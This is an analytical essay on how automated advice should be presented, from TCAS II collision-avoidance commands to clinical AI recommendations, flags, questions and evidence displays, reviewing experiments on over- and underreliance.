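The 34% is almost certainly far too high. Most of the responses counted as opposite were to "Level off", and in the cases the researchers checked, the aircraft had been climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average. The standard manoeuvre changes vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute each second. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react has three seconds left before the check, enough to slow a climb of 2,100 feet per minute to about 650. The aircraft would still be climbing, so the first method could count a correct response as an opposite one. FlightGlobal reported that pilots' and controllers' associations called the trend of non-compliance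 "alarming", but they were reacting to the first edition, which had only this harsher method.

Even under the revised method, pilots fully followed only 31% of commands to climb or descend, the most urgent kind. Among the 38 aircraft flying level when such a command came, the pilots of two followed it fully and the pilots of 24 did not respond at all. The researchers did not investigate why. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged it harmless, but compliance was also poor at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see other traffic in time. The FAA says pilots may hesitate because they are reluctant to depart from a controller's clearance or fear later scrutiny.

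The rarity of advisories probably contributes as well. In *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2021) calculate that one advisory occurred every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, which gives little practice at a response that should be instinctive.

Radar is also imprecise for this purpose, since the tracking system updated only every four seconds and estimated vertical speed imperfectly. Flight recorder data would settle many of the doubtful cases, but airlines seldom share it. The researchers say that their study is "not well placed" to determine whether non-compliance makes flying less safe. In the few close encounters involving a single command to climb or descend, aircraft passed about 460 feet apart vertically on average when the pilot followed it (seven cases) and about 280 feet apart when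 the pilot did not respond (26 cases). One would expect more separation when pilots comply, but the encounters may have differed in other ways. There was no consistent relationship between compliance and separation for "Level off" commands.

The study also doesn't show how often pilots responded correctly when the tool was right and when it was wrong, because it does not establish which advisories were necessary. About 65% of the advisories were "Level off" commands. These typically occur when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet from another's, and TCAS II may issue one even when the controller has separated the two aircraft correctly. Ignoring such a command breaches procedure, but often it would have done no harm.

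### Conflicting commands at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller had told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS II issued an instruction to climb in their cockpit and an instruction to descend in the 757's. The Russian crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS II, so both aircraft descended.

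Either source of commands could have prevented the accident if both crews had followed it. Because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their commands, each crew's safety depends on the other's compliance, and a pilot who disregards a command can be worse off than if the other aircraft had no system. The FAA's rule gives the advisory priority over the controller's instructions, so pilots do not have to choose between them. The rule also accounts for controllers' poorer information. Their altitude data may be older, and they do not know about an advisory unless the crew reports it.

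Version 7.1 also improved how the software responds when a crew doesn't follow its command. According to SKYbrary, version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse a command when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Version 7.1 detects that one crew is not complying and reverses the command given to the crew that is.

Manufacturers have since enabled the autopilot to fly the commanded manoeuvre. Airbus presents its version as a remedy for poor compliance, along with a function that makes advisories less frequent in congested airspace. The FAA notes that an autopilot may manoeuvre more gently than a pilot but start sooner. Pilots should still watch the autopilot and take over if it departs from the command. Because a pilot now complies by leaving the autopilot to fly, weak and missing responses ought to become less common, though the radar study did not compare aircraft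 with and without the autopilot function.

### When a command is the better output

As in a stall, the clearest reason to use a command is time pressure. A pilot with 35 seconds or less cannot work out two flight paths and compare the options, and every second spent trying reduces the separation a manoeuvre can achieve. Time is also short in parts of medicine. An automated defibrillator tells a bystander when to deliver a shock because a person in cardiac arrest cannot wait while people discuss the heart rhythm. But most diagnoses allow at least a few minutes for thought, and a judge deciding on bail or a sentence normally has longer.

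The command can still be wrong, however, and the pilot has too little time to check it, so the system has to be tested beforehand. TCAS II has a narrow task with a few measurable inputs, and its developers ran millions of simulated encounters. Their safety studies estimated that it would reduce near-collisions by more than 90%, even counting the few it would cause. Some medical devices can be tested in a comparable way. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise treats time-critical software more strictly because its users cannot review the reasoning. A language model that answers open-ended clinical questions is much harder to test this way, and in law people often disagree about the right answer.

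Few decisions outside aviation need this kind of coordination. A resuscitation team needs one set of instructions, and two doctors can harm a patient by prescribing drugs that interact. But a doctor who rejects a tool's diagnosis does not usually make it dangerous for another doctor to accept one. Judges who treat similar cases differently may be unfair, but one judge's decision does not require another judge to make a complementary one. A flight crew that restricts its own collision warnings also affects other aircraft. Pilots can set TCAS II to give traffic advisories only, and other aircraft then treat that plane as if it had no system to coordinate with. Michalski and Drozdowski found this setting in use at higher altitudes on 696 of 122,068 airline flights, and they believe most cases were mistakes.

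Obeying a TCAS II advisory unnecessarily also usually does little harm. Suppose that only one advisory in 100 is needed, and that ignoring a needed one is 10,000 times as bad as levelling off for nothing. To break even, a softer message would have to reduce compliance with needless advisories by 0.01/(0.99 × 0.0001), or about 101, percentage points for each point of compliance lost on needed ones. Even eliminating every needless manoeuvre would reduce it by at most 100 points, which is too few to justify losing one point on the needed advisories. These numbers are invented, but they show why a command can be worth obeying even when it is usually unnecessary. Needless surgery or detention does serious harm, so medicine and law generally can't rely on unnecessary compliance being this harmless.

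## Emergency clinicians given flags, summaries or instructions

Emergency clinicians face some of the time pressure that makes a command the better output in a cockpit, but nobody can test their tools as thoroughly as TCAS II, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers have therefore asked whether clinicians decide better when a tool makes no recommendation. They call advice prescriptive if it names an action, as a command display does, and descriptive if it only describes the situation, as a status display does. In one experiment, descriptive advice protected people from a biased tool. In another, clinicians did significantly better with AI than without it only when the tool also made a recommendation.

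### An instruction to call the police or a flag for violence

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight summaries about men in mental-health emergencies and sent either medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each emergency, the researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

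One group had no AI advice. The other four received advice from a biased or an unbiased language model, worded as an instruction or as a flag. The researchers had trained the biased model to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants did not know which model they had. The instruction read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the flag read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model's output was medical help, the instruction version recommended it and the flag version showed nothing.

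Adam and colleagues report odds ratios, where 1 means a man's race or religion made no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man (compared with white) | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
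| Clinicians, Muslim man (compared with religion not mentioned) | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased instructions are statistically significant. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement, but the evidence on race is weaker than this conclusion implies. The 95% confidence interval for clinicians who saw biased flags runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 produced by instructions. In a rough calculation from the published intervals, instructions and flags did not differ significantly in how much race mattered (p ≈ 0.25 for clinicians and 0.07 for non-experts), but they did for religion in both groups. Flags probably reduced the bias, but the experiment doesn't establish that they removed it.

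The participants showed no bias without AI, so they may also have been unusually easy to protect. The summaries stated race and religion outright, and Adam and colleagues caution that a name, an accent or a photograph might have provoked more prejudice. A person who already expects violence from a Muslim man could take a flag as confirmation.

### Whether people weighed the flag or ignored it

A flag can protect people from bad advice either because they check the flag against the case or because they ignore it. The advice's overall effect on decisions gives some indication of which happened.

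| Odds ratio for calling the police when the model advised it | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The non-experts seem to have ignored the flags from both models, since neither of their ratios is distinguishable from 1. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's, which looks more like they were using judgement. However, the difference between the clinicians' two ratios, 1.57 and 0.87, is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05, again calculated from the intervals).

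Even if clinicians did tell the two models apart, they may not have done it by examining each call. The biased model recommended the police more often, and Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found this unreasonable. Clinicians who discount a tool because it raises too many flags will also dismiss its justified ones. In MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam explains that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, whereas a description "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation". Clinicians given a description are therefore also free not to act on it.

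Flags also made useful advice much less influential. Suppose a clinician would call the police for 30% of calls when the model does not advise it. The unbiased model's instruction would raise that to about 54%, but its flag would raise it only to about 40%. For non-experts, the flag would raise it to about 34%, which is not a statistically reliable change. Adam and colleagues measured whether people followed the advice, not whether they chose correctly, so we cannot calculate tool-right and tool-wrong accuracy or compare them with the break-even ratio. If a hospital's model were nearly always right, the weaker influence of flags could easily do more harm than good.

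The flag had surprisingly little influence, given that it left participants almost nothing to decide. They knew that a risk of violence meant calling the police. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots also knew what to do about ice on the tail, yet their status display still misled them. One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline participants had the whole call summary and could form their own view of the man, whereas the pilots had to interpret shaking controls while flying an approach.

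A later hiring experiment supports the finding about instructions. *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that participants showed little bias without suggestions, but followed a severely biased AI's picks about 90% of the time. Adam has suggested that an employer's tool could flag a "possible lack of experience" instead of recommending rejection. The hotline result makes that worth trying, but such a flag could also lead employers to overlook a real lack of experience.

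### Summaries and recommendations in trauma care

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other specialists from six health systems to make decisions in their own field. They judged whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. The 12 cases came from real resuscitations in which the need for one of these treatments was hard to judge. A recorded voice described the child's injuries, vital signs and examination in about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

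For three cases, participants had no AI support. For another three, a screen collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values. For the remaining six, the same screen also showed a predicted risk and a recommendation for each treatment after the report ended. The researchers scripted these 12 recommendations so that nine were right and three were wrong. Because the summary-only version left out both the risk prediction and the recommendation, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

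The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI, a statistically significant improvement. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not significant. When Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two AI conditions directly, the difference was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14, p = 0.15). Decision times did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

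The timing of the answers raises more doubt about how much the recommendation contributed.

| Correct final answers | Answer settled during the report | Answer settled after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The two AI displays worked the same way until the report ended, but participants who would later receive a recommendation were already more accurate, at 64% against 55%. A little of this gap arises because some of them corrected early mistakes after seeing the recommendation, and the first column leaves those mistakes out. Including them would lower the 64% only to about 61%. The rest of the gap may be due to chance or to differences between the cases, but it can't be due to the recommendation, which nobody had seen yet.

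In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, participants answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. When a wrong recommendation appeared in time, they decided correctly in 36 of 71 decisions (51%), compared with 132 of 203 (65%) when the recommendation was right. The 36 correct decisions are weak evidence that participants could resist bad advice, because in 29 of them they had chosen the right answer before the recommendation appeared and kept it. In 12 decisions, participants first answered after a wrong recommendation appeared, and they agreed with it in six.

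Underreliance was more common than overreliance. In 51 decisions, participants kept a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation. They changed a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation 15 times, and a right answer to a wrong one after an incorrect recommendation twice.

These changes allow a crude estimate of whether removing the recommendation would have done more good than harm. Without it, participants would have lost 15 corrections in the 203 decisions where the tool was right (7.4%) and avoided two errors in the 71 where it was wrong (2.8%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is about 0.4. The break-even ratio for a tool that is right 75% of the time is 3, so removing the recommendation would help overall only if being misled were about eight times as bad as missing a correction. The estimate is fragile, since a third error would raise the ratio to about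 0.6, although reaching 3 would take many more. It also leaves out people who waited for the advice before answering.

The advice was probably safer because it came late. Participants who already had an answer could use the recommendation as a check, and several described it that way. One emergency physician wrote that a recommendation different from their own thinking was useful even when wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". In the hotline experiment, by contrast, the advice came with the call summary, and the clinicians were choosing between the police and medical help, which is not a strictly medical decision. They may have had weaker opinions of their own to compare with the advice.

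### What trauma providers wanted from the tool

Before the experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians about what such a tool should display. Seventeen wanted the recommended treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive it, and 15 wanted the patient information behind it. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed, which is odd, because it is hard to judge how much weight to give a recommendation without knowing how often the model is wrong. In interviews, some physicians found a risk level hard to use by itself. One said the obvious response to a "medium risk" label would be "is it recommended, or is it not?"

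After the experiment, participants ranked the summary with a recommendation significantly above having no AI support. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of overruling the tool. A surgical resident wrote, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says", assuming that its training reflected the best standard of care. A junior doctor can thus feel pressure to follow a recommendation without being persuaded by it. If the hospital stores the recommendation in the patient's record, a lawyer could later use it as evidence.

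Participants had fewer worries about the summary, which one called "pretty objective". That confidence may be misplaced, because a summary can emphasise the wrong finding or leave out one that nobody has collected yet. Mastrianni and colleagues also warn that people may examine a summary less critically than a recommendation. They planted errors only in the recommendations, so their experiment did not test the effect of a misleading summary.

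### How often physicians catch an unsafe dose

There would be little reason to withhold AI recommendations if clinicians reliably caught the bad ones. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether physicians catch them in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. They prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the doses an AI tool recommended and could revise their own. The researchers had scripted the tool's advice to be safe for four of the patients and dangerously high or low for two.

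Festor and colleagues then asked physicians whether they would stop the tool if it were about to give its doses automatically. The physicians would have stopped it in 83% of the unsafe cases and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. Physicians had asked for a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so such a request is weak evidence that they had noticed the danger.

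Even the 83% was measured under favourable conditions. The physicians had no time limit, had already chosen their own doses, and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on patients in practice. A third of the advice was unsafe, which would have kept them alert. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made physicians seem better at catching unsafe advice than they are.

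If the same rates held for a tool that gave unsafe advice 5% of the time, physicians would let through eight or nine of the 50 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000. They would also stop about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Stopping safe advice often does no harm, because the physician's own dose may be just as good, but nearly nine in ten stops would be unnecessary. A physician who learned this from experience might well stop the tool less often.

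Physicians could also reject a dose as dangerous and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician moved from their original dose towards the tool's dose, as a fraction of the distance between them, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were much further from what physicians had chosen, the average change in the vasopressor dose was 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would help where a senior colleague is available.

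In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the 19 physicians with usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704. Almost all the extra looks went to the recommended doses. The four explanations displayed beside them did not clearly attract more attention, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Physicians also did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they may have compared the tool's dose with their own. If so, their earlier decision protected them more than the explanations did.

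After each physician decided whether to stop one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the tool, but the nurse persuaded them not to.

### A larger test in difficult sepsis cases

A newer experiment compared recommendations with less prescriptive advice, using a real model and many more physicians. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 US critical-care physicians in late 2025. Each chose fluid and vasopressor treatment for four to six difficult cases, with 14 to 16 options per case. A panel of five experts had rated every option beforehand, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

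The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They expected the less prescriptive forms of advice to protect physicians' own reasoning. On past records from 6,928 patients, the model's treatments had looked better overall than those the original clinicians chose, but not in the complex cases.

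| Form of advice | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did best, although always following it would have produced much worse results than physicians achieved without AI. Only their advantage over the group given options to avoid was statistically significant. On the preregistered measure, which used the experts' full seven-point ratings, that advantage was barely significant (p = 0.049). No form of advice was significantly better or worse than none.

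This is a bad result for restriction, because the conditions strongly favored it. The recommended treatment was optimal only 31.8% of the time, which makes the break-even ratio only about 0.5. Yet accuracy was 8.4 points lower with options to consider than with the single recommendation. If that difference is real, the restriction either lowered accuracy by at least 26 points where the recommendation was right, or also lowered it where the recommendation was wrong. The difference could be chance (p = 0.14), but there is no sign of the large gain expected if recommendations mainly misled people.

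Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to "advice adaptation". Physicians often moved towards a poor recommendation without fully adopting it, for instance by accepting the fluid plan but changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from it, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians. When the advice was good, they chose neighbouring treatments less often than unaided physicians did. In one case, the share who chose to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if it failed rose by 24 percentage points, even though the model could not recommend conditional plans.

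Some physicians still copied bad advice. The recommendation raised the share who chose exactly the treatment it named from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The researchers added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data, so it offers a plausible explanation of the result but does not test it.

Adapting a bad recommendation helps only when it is close to a good treatment. In these six cases it often was, since treatments one step from a poor recommendation were far more likely to be optimal than those further away. In Festor's simulation, where the unsafe doses were extreme, moving partway towards the advice would usually have made the prescription worse. The benefit of a direct recommendation may therefore depend on how often the tool is wrong and by how much.

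The physicians' comments give some reasons why the less prescriptive advice did not help. Seven wrote that the AI made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of these had received a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Several physicians shown options to consider were frustrated when the tool offered conflicting treatments with similar confidence. Of those shown options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do. Seven comments from 228 people are weak evidence about reasoning, but they are consistent with what some of the trauma providers reported. An experienced doctor may find it easier to challenge one definite recommendation than to interpret several hints.

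## Questions and evidence in place of a verdict

Emergency clinicians could often infer a recommendation from their tool even when it only flagged a call or listed options. A tool can reveal less by asking a question for the person to answer, or by supplying evidence and leaving the conclusion to them, so that they have no answer to copy.

### An explanation rewritten as a question

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. They compared no help, an AI system's explanation, and the same kind of information phrased as a question. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* describes one of the statements, about violent video games, and the question that went with it. The explanation in this table is an illustration with the same content.

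| Condition | What the participant reads |
|---|---|
| No help | Violent video games cause aggression: one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. |
| Explanation | The same statement, and: One aggressive player does not show that everyone who plays such games becomes aggressive, so the conclusion does not follow. |
| Question | The same statement, and: If one person who played a violent game was aggressive, will anyone who plays one be aggressive? |

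People recognised significantly more of the flawed statements with questions than with explanations or no help. Dudley College's blog post *Stop Asking AI to Write Things. Start Arguing With It* gives the figures as 44% with no help, 57% with explanations and 67% with questions. The post does not name the study, but it describes an experiment with the same number of people and the same three conditions.

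The experiment tested how well people reason with an AI that is always correct, so it can't show whether they would resist wrong advice. The results are still unusually favourable to restriction, because people were about ten points more accurate with the question, which withheld the answer, than with the explanation. If that were true in general, questions would be preferable however reliable the tool was, unless they also made people worse at handling its mistakes.

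A faulty system might well lead people to reject a sound argument by asking a pointed question about it. Danry and colleagues report the improvement for flawed statements, but people who had become more suspicious of every argument would also catch more flawed ones, and they would wrongly reject more valid ones.

On the other hand, explanations may be particularly harmful when the AI is wrong. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), from the same MIT laboratory, describes an experiment in which 589 people judged news headlines. Deceptive AI explanations strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than incorrect AI labels without explanations did. A question can therefore be safer than the explanation it replaces even if the question carries some risk of its own.

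The logic task also suits questions unusually well. The video-game argument contains everything needed to judge it, so a reader who stops to think can find the flaw. But a doctor who never learned a relevant fact can't get it from a question.

### Questions about the person's own reasoning

In medicine, the most recent work on questions has not yet been tested in a controlled study. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, built a prototype for choosing a treatment for chronic low back pain. It reproduces a system that clinicians already use, which predicts how well each of three treatments would work, and adds five questions. One is whether age is relevant, given that the patient is 47, close to a warning threshold of 50. Another is whether the patient's expected recovery could be changed from "no"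 to "yes", which would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%.

Six spine specialists tried the prototype, and in interviews they generally doubted that its questions would help them reflect. Most of the questions concerned things they already considered, such as earlier operations, or thought less important, such as age. They did think the questions could serve as reminders at the end of a long day and help inexperienced colleagues learn how the system works. For example, the system takes earlier operations into account, but a clinician might disregard one from 20 years ago. The prototype added questions to the tool's output but removed nothing, so the predictions stayed on the screen. The interviews did not measure overreliance or underreliance.

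Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) measured both in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 402 people recruited online to predict whether houses had sold for a low price (under $100,000), a medium price or a high price (over $200,000), using eight features such as living area and kitchen quality. Each person judged 20 houses. The three AI groups had help with the middle ten, on which the model was right 80% of the time.

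One group saw the model's prediction, its confidence and the features that had influenced it most. Another had a guided conversation about their own reasoning without being shown the prediction. A third saw only evidence, and a fourth worked without AI. Everyone in the AI groups first made a decision, ticked the features that supported it and rated their confidence.

Suppose a participant in the conversation group predicts a high price because the house is large and in good condition, and is 76% confident. The software calculates the model's confidence in that prediction from those two features alone, and gets 67%. It then adds each of the other features in turn. Including the three bedrooms would raise the model's confidence by 11 percentage points, which is above the threshold of four, so the software asks how the participant's confidence would change if they took the bedrooms into account.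 The participant answers with a slider, and only afterwards sees the 11 points and the corresponding change in past sales data, 2.5 points. Later questions ask about features that may not support the prediction, and about the best case for a different price.

| | Prediction shown | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
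| Switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Mental demand, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 3.89 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Guided questions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and the second effect matters more for a model that is right 80% of the time. The questions lowered people's accuracy by 7.9 points when the model was right and raised it by at most 12.7 points when the model was wrong. The gain was probably smaller than that, because some people who avoided the model's wrong answer may have chosen the other wrong price. The gain is therefore at most 1.6 times the loss, and it would need to be 4 times the loss to break even. The questions would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right less than about 62% of the time. With the current model, they would be worth using only if being misled were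 at least 2.5 times as bad as missing a correct answer.

The two groups' measured accuracy did not differ significantly, so the estimate could be inaccurate. It also rests on only two wrong predictions per person. But it agrees with another of Tian and colleagues' results. People who saw the prediction were significantly more accurate than people working alone, while people who had the guided conversation were not.

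The 54.3% figure also shows how hard overreliance is to measure. People in the conversation group never saw the model's prediction, yet they gave its wrong answer more than half the time. The conversation may have pushed some of them towards it, but others probably made the same mistake independently, because a house that is unusually cheap for its size will mislead both people and models. The 67% for people who saw the prediction must also include such coincidences, which no restriction on the output could have prevented.

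### Evidence for and against each answer

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more general way to withhold the verdict, which he called evaluative AI. As *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes it, the tool may narrow the possibilities to the most likely few, but it doesn't recommend one. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the tool returns the evidence for and against it.

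A doctor treating the woman with low blood pressure and fast breathing might enter "sepsis". The tool could list her fever and raised lactate as evidence for that diagnosis, and the lack of any obvious source of infection as evidence against it. The doctor could then enter "clot in the lung" and compare the results.

Drawing on research into decision-making, Miller argues that people quickly settle on a few plausible explanations and then look for points for and against each. In his view, a tool that opens with a recommendation skips these steps and leaves people to justify or reject a conclusion they didn't reach themselves. He intended his approach for decisions that are fairly important and not too frequent.

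Experiments have produced conflicting results. Kornowicz reports that Le and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features. People given evidence for and against each price made better decisions than those given recommendations or explanations without recommendations, and took no longer.

Kornowicz's own experiment found no such benefit. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates, but answering 50% every time would earn no bonus. One group worked alone. The others saw the model's probability, the evidence for and against a high income, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence on request. The version with buttons was the closest to Miller's proposal, but it did not significantly improve decisions,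 and people engaged only superficially with the evidence.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. Le and colleagues displayed some evidence automatically, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it, and the capsule experiment showed that people often don't open information that is a click away. Twenty facts are also harder to weigh than six. Each of Kornowicz's participants made only four estimates, so luck strongly influenced their scores and could have hidden a modest improvement.

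In a third test, the evidence-only group in Tian and colleagues' experiment saw the features supporting and opposing each price, but no prediction or confidence figure. Like the people who saw the prediction, they were significantly more accurate than people working alone. Removing the prediction therefore did not clearly reduce accuracy, but Tian and colleagues also report no significant reduction in overreliance.

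Older studies that Kornowicz reviews have equally mixed results. Lai and Tan (2019) found that highlighting the relevant words in a text slightly helped people classify it, and that adding the AI's recommendation helped more. A follow-up by Lai and colleagues (2020) found no benefit from adding the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people decided better, and learned more, when they got an explanation with no recommendation. Overall, these experiments suggest that removing a verdict usually does little harm if its supporting evidence stays on the screen, but they don't consistently show that removing it helps.

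### Evidence beside a verdict

Even when a verdict is available, people say they value the evidence more. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, and everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

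Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or whether it was certain. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Every version showed the AI's verdict, so this finding is about evidence that accompanies a verdict. The information people call useful may also differ from the information that determines their decision.

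Warren and colleagues piloted a version of their study that was closer to a test of evidence alone, but abandoned it. Participants had to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. After three sessions, the researchers noticed that participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so they changed the question to one about using the AI's verdict and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The three participants were not typical users, since they were thinking aloud beside a researcher, but their behaviour suggests that good evidence can make a verdict unnecessary if people have time to read it. In ordinary use, people often don't read it. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on a language model's sources only 22–28% of the time.

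*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports further results from what appears to be the same experiment. People were more likely to follow the AI when it was right, and they reported using its explanations somewhat less when it was wrong (48% versus 56%). Some found mistakes by comparing the explanation with the documents, which they couldn't have done with the explanation alone. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Explanations of the model's uncertainty were less successful, and some participants found them contradictory or hard to follow.

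### Arguments for both answers

An AI can also supply evidence by arguing both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this as a way to check AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. They gave 192 participants four difficult two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of the four, and told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

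Participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was correct. Half of them then read two arguments written by an AI, one for each answer. Finally, everyone questioned a chatbot freely and could revise their answer. They could still ask the chatbot for its verdict, but those who had read the arguments had already seen a case against it.

People who read both arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for people who did not. Statistical tests showed no overall benefit from the arguments, and both groups scored below the model's 75%. But reading both arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, and they were significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

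The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if the arguments had no effect on the rest, an overall difference of four points would mean a gain of about 16 points where the model was wrong. If the arguments lowered accuracy where the model was right, the gain must have been larger. This is encouraging for a tool with a break-even ratio of 3, because there is no sign that the losses outweighed the gains. The result needs replication, however, because Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of wrong answers in advance, and each participant saw only one wrong answer. The people who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

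Across the two groups, participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but not always by resisting a wrong verdict. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from what the chatbot said, or both. The remaining 12 included slips, one participant who already knew the answer and six who had learned nothing useful.

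Looking for evidence can also make people more confident in a mistake. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues showed participants long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. The model also guided one group on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong. People who have already read a verdict may look for evidence that supports it, which is a reason to provide the evidence first.

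### Whether the evidence gives the verdict away

One objection to all these designs is that they only disguise the verdict. Few people who read the question about video games will think the AI considers the argument sound. The questions that Fischer and colleagues generated with a language model can reveal the verdict even more plainly. Their sample instruction names the treatment predicted to work best and has the model ask why the clinician would choose it despite the factors against it. One resulting question asked why the clinician would prioritise "conservative care", which shows the clinician what the tool favours. A tool that picks from a few fixed questions can reveal less about its verdict than one that writes its own.

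Evidence can reveal the verdict through simple arithmetic. Kornowicz produced the evidence with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the facts it used. The shares always satisfy

Model's output = average output + sum of the shares.

For the type of model in that experiment, the output can be expressed as log-odds, where zero means a 50% chance. Suppose the average is zero, the facts pointing to a high income add 1.9, and the facts against it subtract 0.8. The output is then 1.1, or a probability of 75%. Kornowicz's bar charts used rescaled values, so participants could not have worked out the exact probability, but they could probably see which side had the larger total.

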